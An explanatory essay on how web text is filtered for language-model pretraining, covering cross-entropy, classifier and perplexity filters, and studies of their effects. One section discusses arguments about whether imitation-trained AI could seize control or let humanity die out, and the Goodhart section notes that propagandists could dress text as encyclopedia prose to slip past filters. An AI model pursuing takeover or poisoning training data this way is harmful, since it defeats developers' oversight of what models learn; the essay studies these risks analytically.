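# Quality filtering of language-model training data as selection by a proxy

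## What a language model imitates, and where a quality filter comes in

Quality filtering is the step in building a language model at which developers decide which texts the model will learn from. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, from trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Developers score web pages with a program, drop those that score low, and train on the rest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the pipelines behind GPT-3, Llama and PaLM all included such a step. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot measure directly, here called quality.

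### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, developers split the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The model then receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that that token would have had a higher probability. It repeats this over the whole corpus. Course slides from Vassar (2025) describe the procedure as self-supervised because the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) observe in *The FineWeb Datasets* that predicting the next token covers almost anything one can do with text. For example, a model that correctly continues an English sentence followed by "translated to French is" has translated the sentence.

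The number that training pushes down is the cross-entropy. For a single token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came, so a confident wrong forecast costs a lot. Cross-entropy is the average of this cost. Write p for the distribution of the training text and q for the distribution the model produces. Then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

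H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)) and measures the extra bits needed because q differs from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training cannot change H(p), so the only way to lower the loss is to bring q closer to p. This is an imitation objective, because its target is the distribution of the texts themselves. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among four tokens.

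*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces prediction with the phrase "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A reader might complete it with blue, green or clear, but is unlikely to choose refrigerator. Suppose that writers in some corpus choose blue half the time, and clear and green a quarter of the time each. Three models might make the following predictions.

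| Model | blue | clear | green | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the writers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Leans toward green | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| Nearly always blue | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.34 | 1.84 | 10.1 |

The last model concentrates its probability on the most common word and does far worse than the others. Next-token loss rewards matching how often people write each completion, not finding the best one, so a dull phrase that people write one time in four should get a probability of one in four.

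If a filter drops every page on which the water is green, blue makes up two thirds of the remaining cases and clear one third, and the model with the lowest loss gives green no probability. The filter has changed p but not the loss function or the training program. A real model has limited capacity and data, so it reaches p only approximately, but it still approaches p, and the filter affects the model by changing p.

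### From Common Crawl to a training set

The raw material for most open models is Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has grown since 2007. The August 2026 snapshot alone holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Much of this is navigation menus, cookie notices, advertisements and lists of keywords meant for search engines rather than prose, and the same article may appear on dozens of mirror sites. When the compilers of the Pile, a well-known dataset, counted its 13-token sequences, the most common were strings of repeated characters, including a row of dashes that appeared 11 million times (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024).

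A pipeline for cleaning this up usually begins by extracting the main text from each page's code. Penedo and colleagues found that the choice of extraction tool matters, because Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept so many menus that models trained on them did clearly worse. The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in the wanted language. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of documents pass as English at a threshold of 0.65. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and often pages with adult content.

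Penedo and colleagues next removed duplicates using MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as copies if all eight fingerprints in any group match, a setting aimed at pairs that are at least 75 percent alike. Removing copies can also change the quality of the remaining text. When the team removed copies across all 96 snapshots at once, working back from the newest, only about a tenth of one 2013 snapshot was left. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the discarded text, and the kept text had more advertisements and formatting problems. The likely reason is that good pages stay online and turn up in crawl after crawl, whereas junk tends to appear once. The team went back to deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens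 instead of 4 trillion.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, gives document counts for the English web portion of the models' training data, which was drawn from 104 snapshots.

| Stage | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted pages | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rules and language identification | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
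| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| In the final mix, after sampling by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

Pipelines for other languages keep an even smaller share of documents. For the small German-first model described in *From Data to Device* (2026), language identification reduced 2.3 billion documents from one snapshot to 19.2 million, and 1.87 million, or 0.08 percent of the original number, remained at the end.

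Quality scoring is the last step, and the only one meant to judge which of the remaining texts are good. A classifier, a perplexity measurement or a larger language model scores each document, and the developers set a cut-off. The fraction that survives is the keep rate, k. When Penedo and colleagues reduced the 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb dataset to the 1.3 trillion of its "educational" subset, FineWeb-Edu, k was about 0.09. Developers can also use scores to set how often a page appears in training. The Olmo 3 team did this after ranking pages within each of 24 topics. In the example plotted in their report, the bottom 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Albalak and colleagues list three large datasets (MassiveText, RefinedWeb and Dolma) that were built without a quality filter, and they treat the benefit of such filters as an open question.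 In results since their survey, filtering has mostly helped, at least as measured by test scores.

### What the word "quality" covers

The score is a proxy for quality, but people who build filters use "quality" in at least three senses. One is resemblance to trusted sources. Albalak and colleagues warn that "high-quality" has no settled definition for pretraining data, then narrow it to text that people wrote and probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and journal articles. A filter based on this sense measures how closely a page resembles a reference corpus of such text.

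Another sense of quality is human judgment. Xie, in *What is data quality?*, lists what makes a single document seem good to a reader: it is grammatical, neither repetitive nor random, rich in facts, perhaps open about its reasoning, and not an advertisement. Filters that ask a language model to grade pages try to measure quality in this sense, with mixed success. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three students grade each of 100 pages from 0 to 5, using the same rubric a language model had used. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower. The study used pages whose classifier scores had proved easy to change, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

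Xie argues for a third sense, in which data are good if a model trained on them scores well on the tasks people will use it for. Quality then depends on the task, the model and the computing budget, and it is a property of a whole distribution rather than of a single document. If the best page on the web existed in a million copies, a filter that scored each page separately and kept the million best would keep only copies of that page. *DsDm* (2024) treats data selection in this sense as an optimization problem, choosing from a pool of candidate data the training set that maximizes performance on given target tasks. Xie concedes that choosing data to suit the evaluations is a way of leaking the test, normally a serious error in machine learning, but thinks the damage is limited because the true test is how well the model serves real users.

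A filter can improve the data in one of these senses and worsen it in another. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered at various keep rates, with each filter built to recognize a different reference corpus. As the keep rate k fell, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. The models' loss on the reference corpus typically fell at first and then climbed. For two of the corpora, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference corpus worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. If the models fit their training text closely, the decomposition above implies that the filtered text had moved further from the trusted sources while test scores improved.

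### The case for imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an essay in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a sufficiently advanced AI system that has learned to imitate people will very probably not seize control and let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell from a person, and a sufficiently advanced imitator would not be such a poor imitation. Cohen and Hutter do see a serious risk in long-term planning agents, including those built by reinforcement learning (training by reward), because developers train them "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

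The best-known doubts about the argument concern what might form inside an imitator. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) reasons that people make decisions by planning, so a competent imitator of those decisions should come to contain a planner. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the worry, "achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X the way a human would", so a learner that prefers simple rules might adopt the first and pursue X without human limits. They reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that even the most painstaking human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of achieving X. They concede that part of this reply would fail if the data contained only optimally planned actions, but they set that case aside because people cannot in general recognize optimal plans, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble such a dataset.

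A quality filter is a crude step toward training on optimal texts, though no filter in use comes close to finding them. It discards ordinary writing and keeps what scores well. The target that Cohen and Hutter call safe is indistinguishability from humans, but a filtered corpus contains only the human writing that some program has rated above a cut-off. The core of their argument still seems to hold. If people wrote the pool, they also wrote every page that passes the filter, and no page on the web, however high its score, records a successful takeover of the world. It is less clear how far we can still expect a model to behave within the ordinary range of human behavior once developers have chosen that range by a score.

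The pretrained model also matters for later training. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe today's leading language models as reinforcement learners with a KL penalty for straying from a purely predictive base model. The penalty is used because a reward that differs even rarely from what the designers want can lead to very bad outcomes. The researchers find that the penalty can fail to restrain the system. When it works, it keeps the system close to a distribution that a filter has already shaped.

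### Goodhart's law

The worry about selecting by a proxy goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a pattern seen in past statistics is likely to break down when someone starts using it to steer the outcome. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which this happens. Its basic model has a regulator who cares about a goal G, can see only a proxy M, and permits whatever satisfies M ≥ c for some threshold c. A text filter fits this model, with a document's quality score as M.

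Two of the variants arise from selection alone. In the regressional variant, choosing high scores also chooses errors that happen to raise the score. For example, a classifier that favors footnotes will accept some nonsense because it has footnotes. If true quality and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a page that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. In this simple case, a higher threshold still yields better pages on average, but Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the effect occurs with every inexact measure. In the extremal variant, selection reaches pages outside the ordinary range, where the proxy and the goal are related differently. When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered for resemblance to mathematical web pages, test accuracy fell again at the strictest setting, and they suspect that the pages had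 become too specialized.

How badly a strict threshold fails depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that normally distributed errors do only mild harm, whereas errors with a heavier power-law tail than the goal's can make proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) remarks that typical outputs avoid the extremal problem and that optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. This is another reason to value imitation, since an imitator's outputs are typical of its training text, though filtering that text changes what is typical.

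The remaining variants require someone to act on the texts or on the score. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the proxy by some means other than improving the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length: informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to favor length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz came close to testing this directly for web text. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. All three quality classifiers they tried gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. With a cut-off of 3, between 5 and 7 percent of the rewritten pages passed the filter after scoring 2 or worse in their original form. These figures are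 approximate because the rewriting was automatic and surely changed some content.

In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the proxy for their own aims. A publisher who wanted propaganda in the training data of future models could write it up as an encyclopedia article. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors might manipulate web text in this way to get past quality filters.

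## Classifiers trained to recognise trusted sources

The most direct way to score a page's resemblance to trusted sources is to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to tell a trusted collection from ordinary web text. The page's quality score is the probability that the classifier gives to "trusted". Albalak and colleagues group such methods under distribution matching, the selection of data that resemble a target distribution. The methods aim for that resemblance, but the strictest filters can move the training text away from the trusted collection. *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), retitled *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* for ICML 2026, attributes this to what the score measures.

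### The recipe

Developers train these classifiers on positive examples from a reference corpus and negative examples drawn, usually at random, from the unfiltered pool. A document's origin serves as its label, so nobody has to label documents by hand. But the negatives include good pages, so training lowers the scores of similar pages along with those of junk.

A program then turns each document into a list of numbers. For GPT-3, OpenAI assigned every word to one of a fixed number of slots and counted the document's words in each slot. FastText, an open-source library used in many later filters, learns a list of numbers for each word, and optionally for each pair of neighboring words, then averages these lists over the document. Nait Saada and colleagues used sBert, a small neural network that condenses a text into 384 numbers.

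The classifier itself is usually a logistic regression or something close to it. It multiplies the document's numbers x by learned weights w, adds up the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Training adjusts w and b so that positives score near 1 and negatives near 0.

Simple classifiers are popular because a filter has to process the whole pool, which may hold trillions of tokens. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a fastText classifier trained on carefully chosen examples can outperform asking a language model about each page, which takes much more compute. Such a classifier averages words and word pairs, so it can pick up the vocabulary of reference works, but it will give almost the same score to a sentence with the right date and the same sentence with the wrong one.

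Finally, developers need a rule for deciding which documents to keep based on their scores. Nait Saada and colleagues scored a sample of the pool to estimate how the scores were distributed, then kept the top fraction k. Other developers set a fixed cut-off score. For GPT-3, OpenAI made the selection partly random.

### GPT-3's rule

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that unfiltered or lightly filtered Common Crawl tended to be of lower quality than curated datasets. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained a logistic regression to separate raw Common Crawl from a mixture of Wikipedia, a corpus of web books, and WebText, a collection of pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. They then drew a random number for each Common Crawl document and kept the document if

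Pareto(α) > 1 − score,

with α = 9. A Pareto distribution produces mostly small numbers and now and then a large one. The function that OpenAI used comes from the numerical library NumPy and draws from a shifted version of the distribution, which starts at zero. Its density, according to NumPy's documentation, is α/(x + 1)^(α+1). Integrating from t upward gives the probability that a draw exceeds t, which is (1 + t)^−α. With t = 1 − score, the chance of keeping a document becomes

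P(keep) = (2 − score)^−α.

| Score | Chance of keeping at α = 9 | Chance of keeping at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With α at 9, the rule is strict enough to keep even a page that scores 0.9 less than half the time. OpenAI's team chose this value to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText, and kept the random element so that some documents unlike the trusted ones would still get in. Many can get in, because low-scoring pages are so common. A page that scores 0 has a 1 in 512 chance of being kept. If 99% of pages scored 0 and the rest scored 1, about one in six of the pages kept would be a page that scored 0.

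Processing reduced Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or 1.3 percent. Part of that reduction came from removing near-duplicates, which shrank the data by about 10 percent on average. OpenAI also added the trusted corpora directly to the training mix and gave them extra weight. WebText2, an enlarged WebText, supplied under 4 percent of the available tokens but 22 percent of GPT-3's training examples. The filtered Common Crawl text supplied 82 percent of the tokens and 60 percent of the examples.

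The keep rate depends on both α and how the classifier's scores are distributed over the pool. *The Pile* (2021) used the same rule with a fastText classifier and an open re-creation of WebText as the positives. With that classifier, α = 9 would have kept 6.0 percent of the text. *The Pile* used α = 3, which kept 23.9 percent, to reach its target size. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports on models trained at several values of α.

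### From Reddit links to chatbot answers

The choice of positive examples determines which text the filter scores as good. That choice has changed a great deal over the years, while the rest of the method has changed little.

Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced WebText as the training data for GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI gathered the links from all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score of 3 or higher, then removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and pages not in English. This standard counts a page as good if a Reddit user thought it worth posting and a few others agreed. That is a low bar, which measures interest rather than accuracy or style and gives Reddit users a say in whose writing counts. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how such filters affect people's descriptions of themselves on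 the web, includes a rebuilt version of GPT-3's classifier, trained with Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText as positive examples.

*LLaMA* (2023) describes how Meta filtered pages for its first LLaMA models with a linear classifier, trained to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly sampled pages. Meta dropped every page that the classifier did not label as a reference. The filter therefore selected for resemblance to the sources Wikipedia's editors cite, more than for resemblance to Wikipedia articles. A news report does well by this standard, but a clear explanation on a personal blog may not, because editors seldom cite such pages.

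Meta gave few details, so *RedPajama* (2024), an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, reconstructed the filter. It extracted 38 million links from the English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the linked pages, and trained a fastText classifier that used single words as features. It discarded everything that scored below 0.25, which left about as much Common Crawl text as LLaMA had used. As with the Pile, the size of the dataset helped to determine how strict the filter was.

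A bigger change came with DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for comparing ways of choosing training data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the DCLM classifier. Its positive examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written requests and responses for training general-purpose assistants, and from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), where people ask for explanations in plain words. The DCLM team paired the forum's questions with the answers that readers had voted highest. The negative examples are a random sample of web text. Neither positive source reads like an encyclopedia, and a page scores well if its wording is typical of a helpful answer to a question.

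GPT-4 generated most of OpenHermes, so DCLM's filter scores web pages partly by how closely they resemble a chatbot's answers. People presumably wrote most of the pages that pass, so a model trained on them still imitates mainly human text, though text selected partly for that resemblance.

DCLM's classifier remains in wide use, often in combination with others. Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM added a second fastText classifier. Its 200,000 positive examples were 190,000 textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by a language model, and 10,000 web pages that a model had rated highly for educational value. Its negatives were 200,000 pages that the same model had rated 2 or lower out of 5, so they included fewer good pages than a random sample would have. The researchers thought that relying on one classifier, as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu do, removed too much of the data, around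 90 percent. Their combination of filters kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

Two other projects define good text by its effect on test scores or its similarity to the tests. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, tested candidate positives by training on them and kept those that clearly improved the resulting model. It then retrained the classifier several times, each time using pages labeled by the previous version as new examples. If nothing outside the loop corrects those labels, an early quirk of the classifier could grow stronger with each round. *FLUX* (2026) pairs DCLM's classifier with one that defines quality as similarity to questions from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. This is quality in Xie's third sense, performance on the tasks that matter, and it brings the same risk of leaking the test into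 the training data.

### What the score ranks

The classifier's training examples come from two distributions. Write p_HQ(x) for the probability of document x in the trusted, "high-quality" set, and p_LQ(x) for its probability in the pool, which the literature calls "low-quality". If the classifier trains on equal numbers from each, its average loss on x is proportional to

−p_HQ(x) log s(x) − p_LQ(x) log(1 − s(x)).

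Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the score that an ideal classifier would assign:

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x).

The quantity r is the likelihood ratio. Because the score r/(1 + r) increases with r, it ranks documents in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Training on unequal numbers of positives and negatives would change the scores but not the order.

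A document can have a high ratio because it is common in the trusted set or because it is rare in the pool. The filter therefore favours documents that differ from ordinary web text as well as those that resemble the trusted set. These two criteria can conflict, for example if the trusted set holds step-by-step explanations and plain articles, and the pool holds a few of each among many advertisements and spam pages.

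| Type of page | Share of trusted set | Share of pool | Ratio r | Share after keeping 22% | Share after keeping 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanations | 20% | 2% | 10 | 9% | 100% |
| Plain articles | 80% | 20% | 4 | 91% | 0% |
| Advertisements and spam | 0% | 78% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Tightening the filter first brings the training text closer to the trusted set and then takes it further away. At a keep rate of 22 percent, the filter removes the spam and leaves text much like the trusted set. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trusted set to the training text drops from 2.26 bits to 0.08. At a keep rate of 2 percent, the filter keeps only explanations, although four fifths of the trusted set is plain articles. The divergence is then infinite because the training text contains no articles. A real model would still give the articles some probability, but it would predict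 them badly.

Nait Saada and colleagues put the general case in a formula. If the filter keeps documents with r(x) ≥ τ, the distribution of the filtered text is

p_filtered(x) = w(x) p_HQ(x), where w(x) is proportional to 1/r(x) if r(x) ≥ τ and is 0 otherwise.

The filtered text is a reweighted version of the trusted set. Trusted documents that resemble the web too closely get a weight of zero. The rest keep the proportions they have in the pool, so plain articles make up 91 percent of the text in the middle of the example rather than 80 percent.

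A cut-off on the score s is also a cut-off on the ratio r, since r = s/(1 − s). RedPajama's cut-off of 0.25 corresponds to a ratio of one third, and DCLM's, which *FLUX* gives as 0.018, to about 1/54. If the scores were accurate probabilities for equal numbers of trusted and web examples, DCLM's filter would accept pages up to 54 times more probable in the open web than in the trusted set. Simple classifiers are rarely that well calibrated, so the number is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many of the accepted pages are far more like the rest of the web than like OpenHermes or ELI5.

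The derivation assumes an ideal classifier. A real one uses whatever separates the two sets, whether or not it relates to quality. OpenOrca, a set of 3 million examples from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, consists of shorter texts than the web dataset that Nait Saada and colleagues filtered, and the classifier they trained on it gave shorter pages higher scores. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the negative examples. Classifiers that copy a language model's ratings are also sensitive to presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia-style rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas they examined.

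### Higher test scores, worse imitation

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether these filters select text like the trusted set. They selected from RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, and trained 350-million-parameter models on about 8 billion tokens each. They always kept enough text that no model had to see the same passage twice, to separate the effects of selection from those of repetition. Their trusted sets came from six sources.

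| Source | Documents | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 3 million | Text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| KnowledgePile | 1 million | Scientific blogs and papers |
| openwebmath | 6.3 million | Mathematical web pages |
| ELI5 | 325,000 | Reddit questions and explanations |
| OpenHermes | 240,000 | Text from GPT-4 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | School science questions |

The team merged ELI5 and OpenHermes, as DCLM does, which left five filters. ARC-Easy was also the main test, so the filter built from it shows the effect of selecting data directly for the test. That filter gave the highest test scores. Accuracy generally rose with stricter filtering for every filter except openwebmath.

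Loss on the trusted set fell steadily with tighter filtering only when that set was ARC-Easy. For the other four sets, loss followed a U-shaped curve and was often lowest at a fairly lenient keep rate. OpenOrca and KnowledgePile were the only sets on which loss was higher after the strictest filtering than after none. The models were small, but a further experiment makes it hard to attribute the curve to limited capacity alone.

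The team divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score and measured the loss on each. As the filter tightened, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth, which the classifier distinguished most easily from web text, but rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The U-shaped curve was the average of these opposite trends. As the formula implies, the filter was discarding the web pages that would have taught the model to predict the less distinctive part of KnowledgePile.

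Losing the trusted documents that resemble ordinary web pages may not matter much, at least for test scores. The distance between a tenth of KnowledgePile and ARC-Easy in sBERT's numerical representation correlated with performance on the test. The researchers also continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either all of KnowledgePile or only its top tenth, using the same number of tokens. The top tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, and the full set did not. The researchers think trusted documents that look like ordinary web pages are probably weaker, because the web contains so much noise. This is plausible, but the results would look the same if the top tenth had more in common with school science questions, regardless of how well it was written.

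If test scores rose because the data resembled the trusted set, a method that copied the trusted distribution more faithfully should do better. Importance sampling does this by drawing documents from the pool in proportions that reproduce the trusted distribution, so in the invented example it would return one explanation for every four articles. The team used a version named CRISP, which sorts the pool into clusters of similar documents and matches the trusted set cluster by cluster. They needed 4,096 clusters for OpenOrca and 260,000 for ARC-Easy. In both cases the resulting models predicted the trusted set well. This also improved test accuracy with ARC-Easy, but with OpenOrca the classifier's filter produced better test scores even though it imitated OpenOrca less well.

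In another experiment the team applied the filter twice. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the pool and treated the result as a new trusted set, large enough to train on without repetition. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this set and kept the top 1 percent of the pool by its scores. A model trained on that 1 percent answered 53.8 percent of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, against 50.1 percent for a model trained on the new trusted set. The researchers take this to mean that filtered web text can beat trusted text even when trusted text is plentiful. But their new trusted set was itself web text that had passed a lenient filter, so the experiment shows only that a second, much stricter round improved on the first. It does not show how the 1 percent would compare with the same amount of OpenOrca text.

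### Is the filtered text cleaner?

Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a definition of quality that needs no trusted set. They call a clean dataset better "data-conditioned" than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data does. If training were perfect, the clean data could never do better, since nothing would beat training on the target itself. Real training is imperfect and limited in length, so the clean data can do better because it is easier to learn from. When it does, a developer with enough clean text has no reason to train on the dirty text, even if the goal is to predict dirty text well.

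To check that the definition captures something real, the team deliberately damaged text. They made several versions of RedPajama-V2, scrambling the order of the tokens in a larger share of documents each time, then trained a model on each version and tested it on all the others. Models trained on less damaged versions mostly predicted the more damaged versions better than models trained on the more damaged versions did. The exception was the model trained on wholly intact text, presumably because its training data contained no scrambled documents. The pattern held when the team repeated the experiment with models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and extrapolated from the results, though the differences narrowed somewhat as the training data grew. Developers could therefore run the test on small models, which take less compute to train.

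One test of a quality filter is whether training on higher-scoring text generally helps a model predict lower-scoring text. A classifier that scored text by its resemblance to OpenOrca failed this test. The researchers also divided the pool into bands by score. Models trained on middle bands predicted both the bottom 30 percent and the top 5 percent better than models trained on those bands themselves, possibly because the middle of the range is more varied. If the scores measured cleanliness in the sense of the scrambling experiment, models trained on the top band should have done best. The researchers conclude that the scores track something closer to style and subject matter. However, they tested only one filter, and a developer who doesn't care how well a model predicts bad web pages has little reason to require that a filter pass this test.

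Their overall reading, reflected in the paper's later title, is that the filters help by removing noise, and that the trusted set serves mainly to show the classifier what noise is not. They recommend using such filters to clear out bad data at scale, "not carving out a tiny “golden” subset". The derivation and the loss measurements support the explanation about noise well. The advice against a tiny subset fits less well with their own test scores, which for most filters kept rising as k fell and were higher for the model trained on 1 percent than for the one trained on 20 percent.

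It is unclear how well the results carry over to large models. Nait Saada and colleagues did most of their testing on ARC-Easy because models of this size score above chance on it. ARC-Easy consists of multiple-choice questions, and a filter that favors explanatory text may help more there than it would with fiction, conversation or other writing. Results on the other tests, including a harder set of science questions and the broad knowledge test MMLU, were noisy. No trusted set was best on all of them, though the DCLM-style mixture was a good all-round choice. After allowing for noise, they also found no clear trend between the best keep rate and the amount of computation spent on training. A concurrent study had reported one, but it selected text by its closeness to the benchmarks, and they suspect that its conclusion rests on extrapolation.

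## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how badly a language model, often one trained only on Wikipedia, predicts each page in the pool. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't need examples of ordinary web text to contrast with the trusted collection. The original version of the method treats the pages with the lowest perplexity as the best.

### The CCNet method

Later papers usually credit the method to *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a pipeline built at Facebook to extract clean text in many languages from Common Crawl. The pipeline first deletes repeated paragraphs, which made up 70 percent of the text, and then sorts the pages by language. For each of 48 languages, the team trained a small language model on that language's Wikipedia. The pipeline uses this model to compute the perplexity of every paragraph, then applies two thresholds to split the pages in each language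 into equal thirds, called the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail.

The scoring model is a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, using counts of how often each run of five tokens occurs in Wikipedia. When a run never occurs there, the model falls back on shorter runs, and finally on how common the token is by itself. The team used Kneser–Ney smoothing, a standard method that takes a little probability away from continuations that do occur and shares it among those that do not. Scoring a page mostly involves looking up stored numbers, so it needs no special hardware. Scoring took 13 percent of the computing time in the pipeline's main step.

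Wenzek and colleagues set separate thresholds for each language because scores were not comparable across languages. They suspected that the scores were spread so differently because the models had been trained on different amounts of text, rather than because the web pages differed in quality. The English model, for example, had about 45 times as much training text as the Gujarati one.

They tested the thirds by training word vectors, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, on each one. The English vectors scored 77.9 percent on a standard analogy test when trained on the head, 74.2 on the middle and 62.0 on the tail. The Polish scores fell in the same order, with smaller gaps. News reports and other well-written pages tended to land in the head, and pages made of keyword lists got high perplexities. But the team kept the tail, since some of it might be useful for particular purposes.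 Others soon treated the ranking as a filter. *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the resulting corpus for pairs of translated sentences, describes the last step in building it as keeping only documents with low perplexity.

### What a 5-gram model finds predictable

Suppose a model trained on Wikipedia reads two correct English sentences. The table gives invented but plausible surprisals for each word in bits, where 3 bits means the model gave the word a probability of one in eight.

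| Formulaic sentence | Bits | Unusual sentence | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | My | 10 |
| town | 8 | gran | 16 |
| is | 2 | grouts | 18 |
| in | 3 | tiles | 15 |
| northern | 5 | quite | 12 |
| Ohio | 3 | beautifully | 13 |
| **Average** | 4 | **Average** | 14 |
| **Perplexity** | 16 | **Perplexity** | 16,384 |

Wikipedia has thousands of articles about towns, so the model can predict most words in the first sentence from the words before them. The second sentence is grammatical, but Wikipedia's editors rarely write about their grandmothers, and "grout" probably never appears as a verb in the model's training text. Each rare word also makes the next one harder to predict, because the model has no counts for word sequences that contain it. The documentation for a set of Wikipedia-trained 5-gram models, hosted by AlphaNeural, includes a real example. The English model gives "I am very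 perplexed" a perplexity of 341.3 and "im hella trippin" one of 46,793.5.

Boilerplate can pass a perplexity filter because it is predictable, even if it tells the reader nothing. A returns policy copied from shop to shop with only the name changed may survive deduplication and still get a low perplexity. Neural scoring models can also copy from earlier in the page, so a repeated line gets a lower perplexity each time it appears. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* that perplexity filters often accept repetitive or patterned noise as valid text.

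Good writing can also fail the filter because the scoring model has seen little text like it. Wenzek and colleagues found that the tail included valid text with vocabulary far from Wikipedia's, such as speech-like blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Text in a dialect that rarely appears in an encyclopedia has the same disadvantage.

A filter can reject documents from the same source as its reference corpus. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a simpler relative of the CCNet score, the share of a document's five-character sequences that also occur in 2,221 longer Somali Wikipedia articles. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15 percent of the collection removed 20.6 percent of its Wikipedia documents but 5.8 percent of those from one web source. An article in the reference corpus should match it completely, so the rejected Wikipedia articles were presumably the short ones left out of it.

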